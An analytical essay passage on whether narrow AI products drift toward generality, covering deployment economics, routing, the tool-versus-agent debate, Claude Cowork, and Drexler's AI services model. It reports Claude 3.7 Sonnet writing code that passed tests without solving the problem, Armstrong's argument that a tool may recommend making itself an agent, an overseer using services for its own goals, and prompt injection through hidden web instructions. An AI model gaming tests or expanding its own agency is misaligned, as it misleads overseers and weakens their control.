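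*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) reached a much more favourable result. It calculated that a company running Magistral Small, an open general model, on a $2,000 graphics card would recover its costs in 0.4 to 3 months. But it compared this with paying for expensive models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and Magistral Small performed anywhere from slightly better than them to about 16% worse. The card could process at most 95 million tokens a month. A provider charging $0.15 per million would process that many for about $14, so the card would take more than eleven years to pay for itself even if electricity were free.

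*Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) also found that whether owning hardware saves money depends on the provider's price. Above eight queries an hour, owning the hardware was cheaper than paying for GPT-4o to interpret images. For text queries that a provider's copy of the small Llama-3.1-8B could answer, the break-even point was 2,684 an hour, far more than the transport managers needed. These studies compare ways of running general models, but a company that runs its own specialised model also needs enough queries to justify the hardware.

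### Sending each query to a suitable model

A company can also use several models and let a router decide which one should answer each query. The break-even rule then applies to each query separately, with no building cost apart from the router's. For a query $x$, the cheaper model is the better choice if

$$c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}} > v\,\Delta e(x)$$

where the left side is the difference in price, $\Delta e(x)$ is the extra chance that the cheaper model gets this query wrong, and $v$ is again the cost of a mistake.

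At the prices in the table, using Flash-Lite instead of Opus 5 saves $0.00945 per query. If a mistake costs $1, Flash-Lite should answer only when its extra risk of error is below about 0.9%. If 80% of queries meet that condition, the average cost per query falls from $0.01 to about $0.0024. The router has to estimate the risk before either model answers, so in practice it will send some queries to the wrong model.

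*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that large savings are possible because most real queries are easy or moderately difficult and a provider's most expensive model can cost 10 to 100 times as much as its cheapest. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases.

Flash-Lite and Opus 5 are both general models, so a company can cut its costs by three-quarters by routing queries between them, without building anything specialised. That leaves much less for a specialised model to save. But routing also makes a specialised model easier to introduce, because it can answer the queries it handles well and leave the rest to a general model.

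### What companies actually use

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that more than 70% of the organisations in its data used three or more models, and that the share using more than six had nearly doubled in a year. The data come from customers of Datadog's monitoring software and run to March 2026. Datadog suggests that companies are choosing the best model for each job.

Some of the variety arises because companies add new models faster than they retire old ones. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in the March records. Datadog doesn't report how many of the models were small or specialised, and the ones it names are general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Smart Model Routing* asserts that most systems still send every query to one fixed model. This is compatible with Datadog's figures, since a company may use three models in three products without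 choosing between them for each query.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams of developers about why they chose their models. Fourteen teams used models without fine-tuning, and 17 used closed models, which only their makers can supply. The teams said that the cost of running the models was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. They also said that a fine-tuned model needs expensive retraining whenever its base model changes.

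One exception, as the break-even rule would predict, was a team with a very large number of queries. It had fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on GPUs the company already owned. Other teams used specialised models for different reasons, such as the need to answer quickly. Four of the five teams that fine-tuned models on examples used them alongside general ones. The interviews took place in 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates for the whole industry.

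Data on small models are mixed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It found that among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones. But companies often run small models on their own machines, and OpenRouter's data don't include that use.

Small models are downloaded more often than large ones. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because automated systems download the same small models repeatedly. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, cites a fairer comparison between the ten most popular models of each size. The typical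 model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical one with over 100 billion. Hugging Face also reports that models with only a few hundred million parameters do useful work in search, tagging and document processing. Small specialized models suit these tasks because the work is simple and there is a lot of it.

### How falling prices change the comparison

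The price of a given level of ability tends to fall as developers learn to achieve it with smaller models. Belcak and colleagues report that Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters, match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier at tasks such as following instructions and calling tools.

This is bad for a company that has already paid for a specialised model, because the saving shrinks while the company is still recovering its costs. Suppose the $2 million model answers 200 million queries a year. If the saving stays at $0.004 per query, the company gets its money back in two and a half years. If the saving halves every year, the company saves $800,000 in the first year, $400,000 in the second and $200,000 in the third. The total can never exceed $1.6 million, so the company never recovers its $2 million.

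The same progress also makes specialised models cheaper to build. A better small base model needs less fine-tuning, and the large model that writes the training examples costs less to use. If the saving per query and the cost of building both fell by 90%, the number of queries needed to break even wouldn't change. Falling prices therefore hurt developers most when a specialised model takes years and millions of dollars to build, and much less when they can make a new one in a week from the latest general model.

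### Narrow products built on general models

Many specialised models already start from a general one. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's general Qwen models. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave a figure of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was over 300,000.

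The counts differ partly because "derivative" can be defined in several ways. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model whose labels mention Qwen. Many derivatives are compressed copies that fit on smaller computers and are no more specialised than the original. If only one in ten had been adapted to a particular task, that would still be over 15,000 specialised models from one family.

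For sub-claim (b), general models may therefore replace narrow models trained from scratch, even as the number of narrow products built on general models grows. A developer who wants only a program that sorts invoices will often find it cheapest to start from a model that can also write poetry and discuss history, because another company has already paid for those abilities.

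## How users and competition widen a product's scope

An invoice-sorting program built on a general model could also answer its users' letters if its developer let it. Sub-claim (c) is that users and competitors push developers to allow such additional uses, one feature at a time. In the oldest version of the argument, which is about agency, people who have a tool that gives good advice will soon want it to act on that advice.

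### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

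Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could build a very capable AI and leave out the instruction to act. He expected such a "tool-AGI" to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

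Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute, had already argued that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what information to gather. Karnofsky thought this argument was vague and didn't address the comparison with ordinary software. Others worried that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work with the data it had and tell its users what other data would help.

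Readers who commented on the repost objected that autopilots and trading programs already acted for themselves because they were faster or better than people, and that demand for such agents would only grow. Some added that anyone who can build the tool can easily build the agent. Karnofsky's own argument supports this point, because if planning and acting are separable steps, a developer can replace the instruction to display a plan with an instruction to execute it.

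Karnofsky had expected the reply that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He thought a programmer that reckless would ignore safety research, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer to what a safety group should work on. But it doesn't contradict the prediction that people will build agents, and most of those who do probably want convenience rather than power.

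### Gwern's two reasons to expect agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern develops that prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, most of which predates current language models. Gwern argues that agents should displace tools because agents are worth more to their users and learn better.

The economic reason is that a person who has to approve each action eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Let $h$ be the share of the time that the person takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole process as

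$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

$S$ stays below $1/h$ however large $k$ becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the trading program cannot more than double the speed of the decision.

The benefit of removing the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the lawyer cuts the job from 60 minutes to 50, which makes it 1.2 times as fast. If a better program writes the draft in five minutes, removing the lawyer cuts the job from 15 minutes to five, which makes it three times as fast.

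The person's contribution may also shrink. In the late 1990s, grandmasters assisted by a chess program chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided such games, even mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This argument is weakest where mistakes are expensive and delays matter little. The lawyer's client may happily wait ten minutes for each draft to be checked if one in fifty contains an error that would cost thousands of pounds. Checking remains worthwhile as long as the errors it catches would cost more than the checker's time. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

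The second reason is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it is given results from random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 of them. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the range with every test and will need only ten. On simple problems of this kind, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from about $1/\varepsilon$ to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

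Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so recordings of its movements contain almost no successes to learn from. The arm will make progress if it can try its best guess and adjust it. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which became superhuman only once it played against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act and so function as a tool. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from its experiments. An agent with little of either could do worse than a tool, and Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train.

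A bigger problem is that the essay defines actions very broadly. Its examples include focusing on part of an input, changing the size of the adjustments made during training, and selecting which examples to train on. A model can do all of this and still only answer questions after training, and Karnofsky would call it a tool. So Gwern gives developers a good reason to let models act while they learn, as they now do with RL, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act.

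### Plans that make use of the AI

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool might itself recommend becoming an agent. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI, which may be far more capable than anything else they own, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. The plan need not include this step explicitly. It might have that result as a side effect, or just lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

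One commenter objected that a tool told to do something "and stop" would not create an agent that carried on. The reply was that this instruction stops the tool after it suggests a plan, but doesn't restrict what the plan contains. A commenter who appears to be Armstrong acknowledged that the argument works in a toy example, and that how far it applies to real systems is a much longer question.

Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that searches a very wide range of plans, and only if people carry out what it suggests. Google Maps searches only for routes on a map, so it can't propose that its owner put it in charge of a taxi company, even if that would be a good plan. The tool in Armstrong's argument has to be general already, or its search would not include plans that use the tool itself as a resource. His argument is about how a general tool becomes an agent, but sub-claim (c) needs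 an argument for how a narrow product becomes general.

Another commenter comes closer to that by asking how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". People can do this without any clever plan. A driver who always follows a navigation app's directions has already given up most of the decision about the route, and may welcome a car that steers too.

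### More agency without more generality

Even if every useful tool became an agent, the narrow ones might stay narrow. Chess engines and trading programs, two of Gwern's best examples of systems that outgrew human supervision, are as narrow as ever. Karnofsky's tool-AGI would be general without being an agent, since it could advise on any subject but could not act.

The same gap appears in a more recent version of the argument, *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. It points out that AI companies are openly trying to build agents because users want them and investors find them exciting. It also makes the stronger claim that models become more like agents as they become more effective, whether or not their engineers want this. One piece of evidence is that Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming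 tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it was still programming, so the example shows unwanted initiative, not a wider range of skills.

Letting a product act on its own can widen its scope if the model behind it is already general. A programming agent that fixes bugs by itself needs permission to open files, run commands and search the web. With those permissions, it can also sort holiday photographs or compare hotel prices without its developer adding anything.

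### From Claude Code to Cowork

Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, is an agent for programmers that works mainly through a terminal, a window for typing commands. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that the company expected developers to use it for coding, and that they did but soon began using it "for almost everything else" too.

Boris Cherny, who leads the work on Claude Code, said in a post that VentureBeat quotes that people were using it to plan holidays, make slides, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plants and control an oven. Anthropic reports that its own marketing and data teams also began using Claude Code instead of its ordinary chatbot, because Claude Code could handle work with many steps.

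Anthropic responded in January 2026 with Cowork, which offers similar abilities without the terminal. A user gives it access to a folder and assigns it a task, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and Cowork plans the steps and carries them out. Fortune (2026) reported that the company built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

This speed was possible because Anthropic had little to add to Claude Code. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes Cowork as ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that limits which files it can reach. Willison, an independent programmer, had long said that Claude Code was a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", because it can do almost any task on a computer by running commands. He asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts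 were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 searches to check which he had already published, and suggested three. The answer was useful, though he had already published one of the three on another site.

Anthropic first offered Cowork to Mac users with subscriptions of at least $100 a month, then within a month extended it to cheaper plans, businesses and Windows users. By July, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* described a service in which every conversation starts as a chat and uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them.

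*How people are using Claude Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software developers still use Claude Code mostly to build, debug and ship code. People use Cowork for a much wider range of work. An automated classifier sorted 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 into 20 kinds of work. A third (33.4%) involved running a business, such as combining scattered updates into a report, while 16.4% involved writing and presentations and only 8.7% were software development. These are shares of a capped sample, so they don't show how much people used Cowork overall.

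Anthropic's intentions explain only part of this widening. It didn't plan for people to use Claude Code for holiday bookings, and preventing this would have meant blocking requests the product could already handle. But it did choose to build Cowork, and it had chosen long before to make its models general. Only the product's scope widened, because the model in Willison's copy of Cowork, Claude Opus 4.5, could write reports and discuss hotels before anyone put it in a programming tool.

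### OpenAI's programming model

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic launched Cowork. OpenAI said the model turned its programming agent, Codex, from a tool that writes and reviews code into one that can do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer".

OpenAI supported this claim with two tests of work outside programming. One of them, OSWorld-Verified, consists of everyday tasks done through a computer's screen. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on it, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex and about 72% for people. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed more than a third of the tasks, so it can't yet do nearly everything on a computer.

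The other test, GDPval, consists of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet. GPT-5.3-Codex won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons, the same as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general model at the time. OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5.2-Codex. The result shows that a model sold for programming was as good at office work as the general model, but not that getting better at programming had improved its office work.

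OpenAI says the new model combines the programming skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It had been selling these two closely related models separately and deliberately merged their strengths, so this was not a case of a programming model that became general. OpenAI doesn't explain why the new model scored much higher on OSWorld, and it may have trained the model directly for that test. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex had almost identical OSWorld scores, so specialising in code had apparently neither helped nor harmed the use of other software.

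Competition probably encouraged both companies, though there is less evidence for this than for the influence of users. Fortune describes Cowork as a more direct rival to Microsoft's Copilot, and Willison expected OpenAI and Google to launch something similar. GPT-5.3-Codex is very unlikely to have been a response to Cowork, since training a model takes longer than the few weeks between the two releases. More likely, the two companies noticed the same demand. But breadth doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI had released a general agent for web browsing in 2025, which Willison called "janky, experimental and mostly forgotten".

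### Reasons to keep a product narrow

A product that takes on more tasks can also do more of them badly. Workers and managers complain of "workslop", AI-generated work so full of mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the tool saved. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic says it designed Cowork with this problem in mind, basing it on a tool that programmers already trusted and letting users steer it as it works.

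*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an agent performs when its product becomes broader. The study tested ten models on the same 496 tasks, drawn from seven existing benchmarks, in two settings. In the domain-specific setting, an agent had only the tools designed for that kind of task. In the general setting, called General AgentBench, it had the tools for every kind of task at once and had to work out which ones it needed. The table shows the scores of two of the models, in per cent.

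| Benchmark | GPT-5, own tools | GPT-5, all tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| WebVoyager (using websites) | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
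| MathHay (maths with long documents) | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench (combining software tools) | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |

Six of the ten models lost between 10% and 30% of their average score in the general setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most, at 31.2%, GPT-5 lost 22.7%, and Sonnet 4.5 lost the least, at 7.0%. Some of the printed averages don't match the separate scores, and Sonnet's loss is only about 1% when calculated from its seven separate scores. But most models clearly did worse on the same tasks in the general setting. A company that wants reliable customer service therefore has a reason to give its agent only customer service tools.

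The loss isn't inevitable, since Sonnet 4.5 and some other models did better on both search benchmarks when they had all the tools. Li and colleagues found that these models were using tools meant for other tasks. In one case, an agent searched a catalogue of AI models directly instead of relying on web pages about them. Most of the ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring tools they don't need.

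Security is another reason for restraint. Anthropic warns that Cowork may delete files if it misunderstands an instruction, and that attackers may hide instructions in web pages or documents it reads. Every extra folder or account a product can reach gives attackers more to damage or steal. Anthropic's help pages advise users to watch for suspicious behaviour, but Willison thinks it unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers. Fear of misuse can also lead a company to narrow part of a product while widening the rest. When OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a tool for nearly everything, it also began sending some security-related requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and asked security researchers to apply for full access.

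Liability makes such risks more expensive for the company that sells or uses the product. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes takes on a new cost with each subject it lets the chatbot discuss.

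#### A diagnostic system that does one thing

Regulated markets give developers the clearest reason to stay narrow. IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

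The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes, excluded several groups of patients, and stated that nobody should use it to detect any other disease. Photographs of the retina can also show signs of glaucoma and other conditions, so its makers had obvious ways to widen its use. But to sell it for a new diagnosis, they would have to go back to the FDA with evidence that it worked. A doctor can still ask a general chatbot any question, so this kind of regulation restricts what companies may sell for a medical purpose more than it restricts what people do.

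IDx-DR is also more autonomous than most medical software, which counts against the idea that agency and breadth grow together. Because no clinician is there to catch its mistakes, its makers had to show in a trial with 900 patients that it was accurate enough to use alone. A system that only advised doctors could have relied on them to notice errors, and would have been easier to extend to other diseases.

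## Whether many narrow services add up to general intelligence

A system like IDx-DR can stay narrow forever and still become part of something general if people connect it to enough other systems (sub-claim d). *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the fullest version of this idea, under the name Comprehensive AI Services. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it in response to the common assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals.

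A service, in Drexler's sense, is an AI system that performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. A bounded task can still require very broad knowledge. For example, a first-rate translation service would need a lot of knowledge about history and engineering to translate books about them, even though it would only do translation.

However many services there are, somebody will eventually want something that none of them does. Drexler's solution is to treat developing new services as a task like any other. At present, people define a problem, collect data, train a system and test it. As AI takes over these steps, the collection of services can produce a new one whenever somebody needs it. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In Drexler's model, the collection can acquire new skills even if no single service modifies itself or learns anything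 after its training, because existing services build new ones.

### How a request would pass between services

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday use of the same idea. Suppose a wheelchair user asks for a rail journey from Leeds to Lisbon. The request might go through these steps:

1. A language service turns it into a list of requirements: the dates, a budget of £900, and step-free access at every change of train.
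2. Three planning services each propose a route.
3. Other services look for faults in the proposals. One finds that a route leaves too little time to cross Paris. The lifts also need checking, but no service in the collection can predict whether a station's lifts will be working.
4. A development service fills the gap. It gathers maintenance records, trains a small model to predict breakdowns, tests it on past cases and adds it to the collection.
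5. The traveller chooses between the two routes that passed every check.
6. A booking service receives the chosen route and permission to spend up to £900. It buys the tickets and stops.
7. A monitoring service watches for cancellations and sends any problem back to the planners.

This collection does more than the "Big Switch" that critics found inadequate after AlphaGo's victory, because its services use each other's results and it can add new ones, so the next person who asks about lifts will find a service ready. But something first had to notice that lifts mattered, that no existing service covered them, and that maintenance records would help. These judgments require a broad understanding of travel, disability and data, and it isn't obvious that a narrow service could make them.

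### Ngo's case for a single system

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman system. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that a collection of services could stay ahead of a unified agent. He thought weak services would be hard to combine into a competitive system, and that powerful ones would each be hard to make safe.

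Ngo's first reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

Ngo accepts that a general system might have separate parts. He objects to the requirement that people specify each part's job, or at least understand it. Developers had already found that end-to-end training, in which a whole system learns together from its final results, often works better than building a system from parts that people designed. If any part that does useful computation counts as a service, even when people can't say what it is for, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and Drexler's model would no longer differ from a single mind.

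Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that could also pick up new tasks quickly without retraining.

Finally, something has to coordinate the services. An overseer that combines them for unfamiliar work would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to follow a plan for months. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. On this argument, the overseer would be the kind of general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

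#### Drexler's replies

Drexler answers the point about end-to-end training by arguing that general ability consists of many tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs. Developers can train a system end to end on any one of these tasks, but that doesn't make it sensible to train one system on them all. In later correspondence with another critic, he added that he expected few direct links between subjects such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, so a network that joined them would gain little.

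Studies of transfer partly support him. Chen and colleagues found that training on one source of legal text rarely helped with another, but training on one type of instruction nearly always helped with others. The programming model that Mehta and colleagues trained seems to have improved mainly by learning to check its work. Ngo's argument requires only that tasks share general skills like this one, which helps with both chemistry and Greek even if learning chemistry may do little for one's Greek.

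Drexler also thinks that single agents look simpler than they are. An agent that can plan a chemical factory must connect its knowledge of chemistry to its planning, and calling it one agent doesn't explain how. Whatever method works inside the agent should also work between services. Services could exchange internal representations instead of text, and developers could jointly fine-tune those that often work together. This is a good reply to the claim that a collection of services can't be well integrated. But each such step makes it harder for people to see what information the services exchange, and Drexler counts that visibility among his model's main safety advantages.

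Drexler suggests choosing the right service by representing tasks and services as points in a shared space, so that a new task is close to the services most likely to help. A search engine matches queries to pages in a similar way, without anything we would call general intelligence. Drexler's method could find the lift service once somebody had asked about lifts. It would be less useful for breaking an unfamiliar request into parts, which is the harder half of the overseer's job.

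Drexler later answered that human institutions already coordinate work without a single mind in charge. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how planning teams suggest options, managers choose between them, other units carry out limited assignments, and monitors report problems. People have reached the Moon even though no one person understands a whole space programme. In Drexler's proposal, AI systems compete to draft and criticise plans, people choose between the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out the parts within fixed budgets.

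The Moon landings show that a group can achieve things that none of its members could achieve or even understand. But everybody who worked on them had general intelligence, and used it whenever an assignment was unclear or a colleague misunderstood it, so the example doesn't show that the members of such a group can be narrow. An organisation whose staff could each do only one thing would be a closer comparison to a collection of narrow services, and it would probably achieve much less.

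Drexler and Ngo also disagree about how long people would keep making the decisions. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and that the company's AI services may then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but thinks competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Gwern's argument about speed is weak here, because a board that makes one large decision a month causes little delay. The greater risk is that board members approve whatever the system recommends because they can no longer judge its advice.

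### What developers have built since 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out, so he wrote it without knowing how capable language models would become. Several of his expectations have held up well. He distinguished learning from competence, and developers still mostly train a model and then deploy a fixed version of it. He expected AI to speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Language models now write training examples and grade answers for other models, and Anthropic built Cowork largely with Claude Code. He also argued that a system could know a great deal about the world and still do a limited job, as a customer service chatbot built on a foundation model does.

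Developers also combine models with search engines, databases and other programs, as he expected. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that such compound systems have become dominant. That claim is easier to defend for products than for the models inside them. For example, Datadog's customers often use several models, but the ones Datadog names are all general.

Drexler was most wrong about how narrow the individual systems would be. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but by 2023 he acknowledged that a single language model could provide many different ones. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* found ChatGPT with GPT-4 more unified than they would have expected from Drexler's earlier writing. Drexler also conceded that the success of these models weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build, though he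 didn't think their success was decisive.

He adapted the model in *Role Architectures* (2023), which proposes that language models play the different roles in a structured system. One copy might draft a plan, a second criticise it and a third carry out a step, each with its own instructions and permissions. Although each role is narrow, the language model filling it is general.

This keeps most of the safety benefits Drexler wanted, because limits on time, money and access don't depend on what else a system could do. But it removes most of the support his model offered for sub-claim (d), because if every service is a copy of a model that can already discuss law, chemistry and train timetables, that model's breadth is enough to explain the collection's.

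Drexler also argued in his 2019 report that general agents would offer no compelling value over services. Users of Claude Code evidently did find value in a more general agent, since they used it for many tasks besides programming. By 2023 Drexler thought that somebody would probably develop general agents. Cowork gives some support to both Drexler and his critics, because it handles a wide range of tasks, as a general agent would, but usually does what a user asks and then stops, as a service would.

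*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this middle ground by contrasting bounded services with two kinds of agent. In a "Cartesian" agent, a language model predicts text, and an ordinary program around it turns the text into actions and keeps track of the job. In an integrated agent, prediction and control would be closely bound, somewhat as in a brain. Current language-model agents are Cartesian. The division makes them quicker to build and easier to supervise, but everything that passes between the model and the program has to go through a narrow channel of symbols, which can cause bottlenecks. Ngo's argument implies that developers will eventually move towards integration to remove these bottlenecks.

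### The patchwork hypothesis

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea of distributed general ability in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their "patchwork" hypothesis is that general ability may appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills and tools before any single agent has it. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates parts of it. A second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

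Part of their case is the economic argument for routing, that customers will want cheaper, more specialised agents because the most capable model costs too much to use for every task.

The patchwork idea's main addition to Drexler is that nobody has to design the whole system. In the travel example, somebody set up the collection and gave it a development service. In a patchwork, different companies own the agents, which find and hire each other through shared technical standards. This version of (d) comes closest to the strong claim, "whatever their developers intend". The company that made the agent for reading filings may have wanted nothing more, and even after the network had become general, the company's tests would still show that its own agent was narrow.

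The hypothesis also leads to different advice. Drexler mostly presents a structured collection of services as a safer alternative to a general agent, although his 2019 report warned that agent-like behaviour might emerge from it. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned that safety researchers test models one at a time and so miss what the group can do. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules and human oversight, with auditable records and reputations that agents can lose.

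They argue that the possibility deserves serious attention, but they don't claim it has already happened. An agent that is "less than fully general" can also still be far from narrow. The agent that divides up the financial report has to understand what such a report needs, so the network may depend on one or two members that are already quite general. Researchers could test this by replacing those members with specialised models and measuring how many of its tasks the network could still do.

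### Mixing models in practice

If models have complementary skills, a mixed group should beat its best member. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of difficult science questions, using 23 models with 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. It combined the models in three ways. In the first, a router picked one model for each question. In the other two, all the models in a pool answered, and the final answer was either the most common one or the one another language model judged best.

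For a pool of models $C$ and a set of questions $Q$, two quantities matter:

$$\text{Oracle}(C) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\max_{m \in C} s_m(q), \qquad \text{Gain}(C) = A(C) - \max_{m \in C} A(m)$$

Here $s_m(q)$ is 1 if model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $A(C)$ is the accuracy of the combined system, and $A(m)$ is the accuracy of one model alone. The oracle score is the accuracy the pool would reach if every question went to a model that answers it correctly, whenever the pool contains one. Adding models to the pool can never lower the oracle score, but the gain can easily be negative.

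Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and two others each answer 30% correctly, independently of one another. At least one of them is right on about 80% of questions. But if the three models together give the right answer only when at least two of them agree on it, they succeed on about 34% of questions, far fewer than the best model alone.

Marjanović and colleagues found such a gap. Larger pools had higher oracle scores but nearly always did worse in practice than their best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, the largest and hardest of the three sets, only pools of models from the same family beat their best member. On the other two sets, some pools of the most accurate models gained about 2% and less than 1%, respectively, when a judge chose between their answers.

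The best single model scored 29.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with one answer per question. With five answers per question from the same model, the best single-model score rose to 32.2% when the answers were put to a vote and 36.5% when a judge chose among them. A mixed pool had to beat these scores, so the comparison was demanding but fair.

#### Specialists that were not better at their specialty

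The study also compared three small models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Meta had turned one into a general assistant, and other developers had specialised the second in physics and the third in chemistry. The general model did better in every scientific subject, especially clearly in physics and chemistry. The specialists solved some questions that it couldn't, but these were spread fairly evenly across subjects, which looks more like chance than expertise.

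The result was weaker for models that did not share a base. Marjanović and colleagues compared the same physics model and a 14-billion-parameter chemistry model with OLMo 3 7B, a general model of similar overall performance. The specialists performed about as well as OLMo in most subjects, including their own, but OLMo was clearly better at maths.

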